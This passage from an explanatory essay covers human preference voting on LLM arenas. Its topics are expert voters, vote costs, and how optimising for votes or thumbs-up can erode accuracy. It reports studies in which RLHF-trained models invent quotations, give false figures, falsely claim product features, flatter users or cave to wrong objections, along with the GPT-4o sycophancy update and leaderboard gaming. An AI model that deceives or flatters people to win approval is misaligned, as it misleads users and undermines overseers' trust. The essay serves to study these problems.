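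This result most likely differs from the small positive coefficient for citation count on SciArena (0.039, or about one percentage point) because Zhao and colleagues measured the number of citations but not their variety. An answer that goes from four citations of four papers to eight citations of eight papers increases both, and it probably contains more information. If it instead reaches eight by citing the same four papers twice, only the count rises. A coefficient for count alone mixes these two changes, so it can be positive when the benefit of additional sources outweighs the annoyance of repeated citations. Hou and colleagues estimated something closer to the effect of repetition. They also left out ties and adjusted for which models and subjects were involved, so the two results would probably differ a little anyway.

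The same pattern appeared in 169 votes from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions. There, people also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, by about 10 points for each standard deviation increase in mismatches. Voters can notice this mistake without opening any sources. It had no clear effect on the verdicts of the study's four LLM judges.

Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists to test the LLM judges. Answers lost between 6 and 20 points for wrong publication years and scrambled titles. They lost only 2 to 4 points when the researchers shuffled the links so that they no longer matched the titles, as one would expect from judges that couldn't open them. The same test on people would show much more directly whether voters follow links, but Hou and colleagues didn't run it. They warn that even experts may judge citations by lazy rules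 of thumb.

### Doctors who vote and grade

The best evidence on experts and accuracy comes from MOOVE, a medical platform on which clinicians vote between two anonymous answers and score each from −2 to 2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. Researchers can therefore compare each vote with the voter's own accuracy scores, which Arena doesn't record. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 votes from more than 736 clinicians.

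In about 5,200 comparisons with complete data, clinicians chose the answer they had rated more accurate 61 percent of the time and the one they had rated less accurate 2.1 percent of the time. In the other 36.9 percent, they had rated the two answers equally accurate. When they rated one answer more accurate, they therefore voted for it about 97 percent of the time. Elhassan and colleagues call preference a poor proxy for safety and emphasise that the winner was no more accurate in 39 percent of votes, but nearly all of those votes were ties on accuracy, so something else had to decide them.

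That figure probably overstates how closely the votes track accuracy, because the same person gave both the score and the vote. Someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their crowd workers. A clinician who overlooks a wrong dose will overlook it in both the score and the vote. The result suggests that doctors rarely vote against the answer they believe is more accurate, but it can't show how often that belief is correct.

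Elhassan and colleagues also argue that surface features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, the safety features (accuracy and harmlessness) reached 0.55, while the surface features (length, clarity and completeness) reached 0.59. All the features combined reached only 0.73, so the two groups largely overlap in what they explain. Calling completeness a surface feature is also odd in medicine, where omissions can be dangerous.

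MOOVE's ranking of models is less informative than its individual votes. The most preferred model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, got a failing score for harmlessness in 18 percent of ratings, compared with 7.2 percent for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models didn't all get the same cases. Only some had to read images of heart traces, a task on which 87 percent of answers failed for accuracy.

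MedArena, another medical arena, checks that its American voters hold a licence. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, expected citations to matter to these voters, but found that they had no significant effect. Bold text did have a significant effect, with a coefficient of 0.631. At that size, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 65 percent of otherwise even battles, with an interval of 57 to 73 percent.

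Doctors gave a reason for 153 of their votes. They mentioned depth and detail in about a third of these, accuracy in a fifth, and references or up-to-date guidelines in a tenth. Some clearly checked the answers closely, including one who complained that a model had cited a reference that doesn't exist. But half of the votes took less than 55 seconds, which is too short to read two answers carefully when a typical one ran to around 4,000 characters. A doctor may spot a wrong diagnosis that quickly but could easily miss a subtler error.

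### Lawyers and invented authority

Percipient, a legal services company, opened an arena for lawyers in July 2026. Percipient asks attorneys for their bar numbers, and the arena includes 55 models, according to LawNext's *Percipient Launches Certera.AI, a Blind Head-to-Head Testing Ground for Legal AI* (2026). Percipient's founder, Chad Main, didn't yet know whether lawyers would vote for the more accurate answer or the prettier one.

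Bob Ambrogi, the lawyer who wrote the article, tried the site with a question about Massachusetts law. One model froze, and the other gave a confident answer based on an irrelevant statute. Ambrogi voted that both were bad. This is only one vote, but it shows how an irrelevant citation that might persuade someone without legal training can lead an expert to reject the answer.

Ambrogi next picked a question he could already answer, so that he could judge the results quickly. Knowing the answer makes a vote more reliable on accuracy, but arenas are meant partly to collect questions that users need answered. A lawyer who already knows the answer is only testing the model, like people who ask about the letters in "strawberry". Both models got the law right, and Ambrogi chose the more detailed analysis.

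Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, runs an internal arena. According to the company's account of the method, *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025), three to ten lawyers compare each pair of answers and explain their choices. Staff then sort the explanations into categories such as trust and presentation. A lawyer might say that the citations made the reasoning easy to verify and that the bold headings were also welcome. These explanations provide information that a vote alone does not. However, Harvey published the results itself, and its own products took the top places.

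### What expert votes cost

Harvey's method also requires many more votes as systems are added. Five systems make ten pairs, so five lawyers comparing every pair on 100 tasks cast 5,000 votes. The same design with the 55 models on Percipient's site would take 742,500. The Bradley-Terry model can work with far fewer because it doesn't need every pair, but Percipient still didn't have enough votes at launch. It supplemented them with bar exam questions, citation checks and other tests with known answers, so its early ranking didn't measure only lawyers' preferences.

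MedArena collected 1,571 votes from 357 people in about eight months. Most of its ratings are uncertain by 30 to 55 points in either direction. The top-ranked model in neurology had taken part in only 13 battles.

Paying experts solves the shortage but is expensive. Hwang and colleagues paid theirs an average of $31 an hour, and comparing three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so three pairs cost about $25, or $8 a pair. At this rate, 20,000 votes would cost about $160,000. Arena doesn't pay its voters, and buying as many votes as its text ranking uses would cost about $75 million at the same rate. Shorter answers would cost less to judge.

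Relying on expert voters also narrows the range of prompts. SciArena covers questions about scientific literature, and MedArena asks doctors not to enter confidential patient information, which rules out many of the complicated cases where they might most want help. Experts may also prefer different answers from the people they serve. A cardiologist might prefer a dense answer about blood thinners that would confuse a patient taking them.

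Even within a field, few people are experts on every question. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 votes from SciArena's wider community, they couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject, and they considered 12 of the other 133 wrong.

Hwang and colleagues asked their experts to reconsider cases in which a language model disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. The experts gave in to the model more often on topics near their specialty than on questions they had written about their own research. To benefit from expertise, an arena would have to match each question to a voter who knows that particular subject.

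## What happens when developers optimise models for votes

Developers can use votes to find out which of two finished models people prefer, but also to change their models. They can train a model to write the kind of answer that wins, or enter several versions in an arena and release the most popular one. Votes that were good enough for comparing models may then become a poor guide to accuracy.

Suppose a model is asked for the heights of 100 mountains. It gives the correct figure for 70 and answers that it isn't sure about the other 30. The voters can't check the heights, so they prefer exact figures. At first this preference rewards only true answers, because every exact figure the model gives is correct. The developer then trains the model to win more votes. A false figure wins as easily as a true one, so this training can't supply the 30 missing heights, but it can make the model give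 a figure every time. The model now wins more votes and, apart from lucky guesses, gives false heights for the 30 mountains it used to be unsure about.

The voters still follow the same rule. An exact figure used to be a reliable sign of a true answer because the model gave one only when it had learned the height, but the training made that sign unreliable. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

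### From votes to training

Developers usually train a model on preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides it into two steps. First, the developer collects people's choices between pairs of answers and trains a reward model on them. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the scores of two answers to predict people's choices between them, just as it uses the ratings of two models to predict votes on an arena. Second, the model being trained writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Having people score all these answers would be too slow and expensive.

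The score can be wrong because people miss errors when they choose, or because the reward model predicts their choices badly. Training can amplify both kinds of mistake. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reviews research reporting that preference training makes answers longer and that much of its measured benefit comes from length. Reward models also give higher scores to lists, bold text, emoji and agreement with the user's views. If developers train against a reward model for long enough, the quality they wanted it to measure falls.

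### An experiment with Chatbot Arena votes

The best-known test of whether such training misleads people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about long stories and articles, using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For each question, the model chose between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice.

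The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers. The judges had three minutes and access to the full passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take about 15 minutes to read. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so unlike Arena's voters, they had a financial reason to check.

After training, the judges accepted the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. To compare how convincing the errors were, Wen and colleagues looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The judges accepted 46.7 percent of its wrong answers to these questions before training and 70.2 percent afterwards.

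Wen and colleagues ran two more versions of the experiment. In one, they trained the reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments instead of Arena votes. In the other, a different small model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because people checking code in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program.

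| | Arena reward model | Reward model for the task | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken judgements, before and after (%) | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time, so the judges were only a little better than chance at the reading task before the training, and barely better than chance after training with the Arena reward model.

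The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations containing figures such as a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy, and a judge agreed with it because of the statistics. In the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs. One failed nearly three quarters of the full test set but passed every test the judge tried.

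The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people much less often.

### What the model couldn't read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the experiment's code cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens during training and gave the reward model no passage at all. GPT-4o rated the truncated text insufficient to answer the question in 86 to 89 percent of cases.

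The model was therefore in the same position as the one with the 30 unknown mountains. It usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so almost the only way to raise the score was to argue more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-style reward model, but gave both models the full text. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 couldn't read passages that long, and they had it reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49 percent to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52 percent to about 50. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing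 text.

In a response that Chandna and colleagues published with their findings, Wen's team said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They added that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and they stood by their conclusion. But the original paper doesn't mention that the passage was withheld, and its readers took the experiment for a standard one.

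The human judges' results remain valid for the answers those judges read. They show what can happen when a model can't find the truth and the person rewarding it can't check the answer, as with some arena questions, such as a request for an obscure date. The results are weak evidence about a leading model that has the information it needs, because learning to be right may then be an easier way to earn the reward.

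The re-examination didn't repeat the human study. Its model still got 28 percent of the questions wrong, and those errors may have become more convincing even as they became rarer. Chandna and colleagues also didn't rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the prompts. They said they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off prompts explained most of the effect. They also accept the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

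### Tests since 2024

Missing information can't explain all the results in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Machine Bullshit* studied models acting as shopping assistants. A customer wanted a particular feature, such as 5G on a phone, but could see only product prices. The assistant had a table of features, which showed either that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or no entry at all. The researchers compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

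| Table entry for the feature | Model claimed the product had it, before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Missing from the table | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Before the training, the model usually treated a missing entry as unknown, but afterwards it did so less than 10 percent of the time. It also made false claims about most products whose tables showed that they lacked the feature. When Liang and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions, its answers suggested that it could still tell which claims were true and that the training had mainly changed what it told customers.

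Like an arena vote, the reward in this experiment can be given before the person discovers an error. A customer who hears that the phone has 5G is pleased at once and finds out later that it doesn't, just as the quiz writer votes before the quiz. But the model is again small, and a sales conversation creates an unusually strong incentive to make false promises. Developers who also reward accuracy should see a smaller effect.

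Stronger models also become less accurate when told to please the user. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. The instruction made every model less likely to answer correctly, and nearly all of them significantly more likely to accept a wrong answer that the user suggested. This shows that capable models can trade accuracy for approval when prompted to, but not that training on votes makes them do so unprompted.

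*FIGS* (2026) comes closer to everyday use. It asked GPT-5.6-Luna 400 questions and then disputed its answers. In the strongest version of the challenge, the model changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 47 cases when GPT-4o was the grader, but in 19 when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same text, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the grader. The model also corrected a wrong answer about as often as it abandoned a right one, so some of its willingness to change was useful. The results show that a newer model still sometimes gives way to false objections, but not whether preference training is the cause.

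### The Llama 4 version that people couldn't download

When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised one of them, Maverick, with a rating of 1417 on Arena. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes that score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to suit human preferences. It also promised to tighten its rules and released more than 2,000 of the model's battles (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In these battles, the experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). When Arena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, behind many older models (Tech Edition, *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

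Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. Voters did prefer the experimental model's answers, but the rating misled developers who planned to build on Maverick, because they couldn't get the version that was rated.

The case shows that tuning a model for conversation can greatly improve its rank. The comparison covered only votes, so it doesn't show that the tuned version made more factual errors. Some of the style may even have helped the people who asked the questions.

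### Choosing the most popular version

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta had tested on Arena before the release, all under names that hid their origin. Google had ten private versions there between January and March 2025. A developer could see how each version scored and publish only the best one.

Picking the highest of several versions' scores inflates the result, even if the versions are identical. If a developer enters ten copies of one model, and each rating has a margin of error of 20 points, some copies will score above the model's true rating by chance and others below it. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. Near the top of Arena's ranking, that could move a model up several places.

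Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, to Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores didn't really differ. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from luck.

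The two sides disagree more about how large the gain can be. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Arena objected that these numbers came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Arena's figure is a more believable estimate of the gain from luck alone because it reflects how many votes a model really gets.

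If voters really prefer one version of a model to another, the difference in scores persists as new votes come in. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, they scored 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Arena argues that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version.

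That assumes the version people prefer is the better one. If the winner of ten versions is the one whose answers most smoothly hide uncertainty, choosing it has much the same effect as training a model to hide uncertainty. When a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to label the released model's score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct for a lucky score, but they wouldn't stop developers from choosing versions whose errors voters miss. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the results of every version and to limit how many a developer can test at a time, for example to three.

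### Who gets the data

Developers also receive prompts when their models take part in battles, and they can use these to prepare the next model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of Arena's data, Google 19.2 percent, models with downloadable weights 29.7 percent, and fully open-source models another 8.9 percent. Arena objected that its own statistics put open models at 40.9 percent, but this is close to the combined 38.6 percent for the two open categories in Singh and colleagues' estimate. Their main disagreement is about whether the distribution is fair. Arena says it shows the best models more often because users get better answers that way.

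They also disagree about access to private testing. Arena says it lets any developer test as many versions as its systems can handle, and that it published this policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena was defending its own product.

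To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena data made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a test of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data (%) | Wins on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
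|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that a model can improve on Arena without becoming better in general. Arena points out that no people voted in the experiment, so it can't show how much a model would gain on the real ranking. This is a good objection, because LLM judges' preferences can differ from people's. Still, it would be surprising if training on Arena's prompts didn't help at all, since some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025.

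The MMLU scores can support either side. The model won more often without gaining academic knowledge, but it lost very little of it. It may have become better at the things Arena users ask for, which multiple-choice questions don't measure. Fact-checking its answers to the 500 prompts would have been more informative than either column.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of a developer making a model worse by optimising for user approval involved ratings in ChatGPT rather than arena votes. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later.

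OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on whether users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI had often found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment and didn't report how much each change had contributed. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

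The usual checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, none of which measured flattery specifically. It also did well in a trial with a small group of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users seemed to like it.

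Neither fixed tests nor user preferences were enough to detect the flattery in this case. A mathematics test doesn't measure whether a model praises bad business plans, and users with bad plans may like the praise. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

### When training on preferences helps

Developers still have good reason to use preferences. A model that has only learned to predict text from the web may respond to a question with more questions, and people's choices help teach it to answer and follow instructions. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* credits RLHF with significant improvements in how helpful, truthful and controllable language models are.

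Preference training can improve accuracy when the model can produce correct answers and people, or the reward model, tend to favour them. The gain from 49 to 72 percent in Chandna and colleagues' experiment came from a reward model trained on general preferences. Arena's fact-checks also showed that OpenAI's flagship models had become steadily more factual while gaining votes, although most other developers' models had not.

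The amount of training also matters. Early gains may come from answering the question asked and avoiding obvious mistakes, which voters notice. Once a model does that reliably, there are fewer legitimate ways to gain votes, and the errors that voters miss matter more. A developer who checks accuracy during training can stop when it begins to fall.

### Separating facts from style in training

One remedy is to base the training pairs on factual accuracy. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes a way to train models to write summaries that stay true to the source. Several automatic measures of accuracy, instead of people, determine which of two summaries the model should prefer. This improved accuracy more than RLHF on human choices, which sometimes lowered it. However, the final evaluation also used automatic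 measures, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to score well on such measures.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) found in *Style-Debiased DPO* that a model can learn the wrong lesson from pairs of answers even when one answer in each pair is correct. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model. The preferred answer was a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own.

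But the model's own answer was often right. If the reference answer is "5,895 metres" and the model wrote "Kilimanjaro rises to 5,895 metres above sea level", the two differ only in style, yet DPO still makes the true sentence less likely. About two thirds of the pairs in one dataset were like this, and 85 percent in the other.

Their solution is to have a language model sort the pairs. If the rejected answer is false, training goes ahead as usual. If the two answers differ only in style, the method swaps them, so that the model's own answer becomes the preferred one. The swapped pairs get a weight that makes the two groups' effects on style cancel out. If *p* is the share of pairs with a factual difference, the weight is:

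*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

With 20 factual pairs and 80 style-only pairs, *p* is 0.2 and *w* is 0.25. The factual pairs push the model towards the reference style with a strength of 20, and the swapped pairs push it back with 80 × 0.25, which is also 20. The difference between true and false answers in the factual pairs remains. Leaving out the style-only pairs wouldn't cancel the push towards the reference style, because the factual pairs also differ in style.

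In a test of recall from a set of stories and articles, accuracy was 56.2 percent before preference training. It reached 56.5 percent with ordinary DPO, 57.3 with a correction for length alone, and 59.2 with the new method. Each method's figure comes from the best point in its training run, which slightly overstates its accuracy. Over three runs, the new method averaged 58.6 percent. The effect was much larger in a test of facts that change over time, where ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5 to 73.8 percent and the new method raised it to 98.2.

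Yamamoto and Kawahara were updating the knowledge of small models and had reference answers. Arena votes don't come with reference answers, so a developer would first have to fact-check both answers in each battle, as Arena has done for some battles. The cancellation also assumes that the style difference is about the same in every pair. That is reasonable when every pair compares a reference answer with an answer from the same model, but an arena pairs hundreds of models with different styles. Some style preferences are also worth learning, such as a preference for numbered steps in instructions for bleeding a radiator.

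A developer could instead let votes shape the style and set a separate minimum for accuracy. *Position* (2026) proposes such a minimum, based on forecasting scores and tests of how well a model's confidence is calibrated, without counting people's approval. Developers would then optimise for these tests too, and a model could learn their particular questions without becoming more accurate elsewhere. Forecasting is less open to this than most tests, because the answers can't be in the training data before the events happen.
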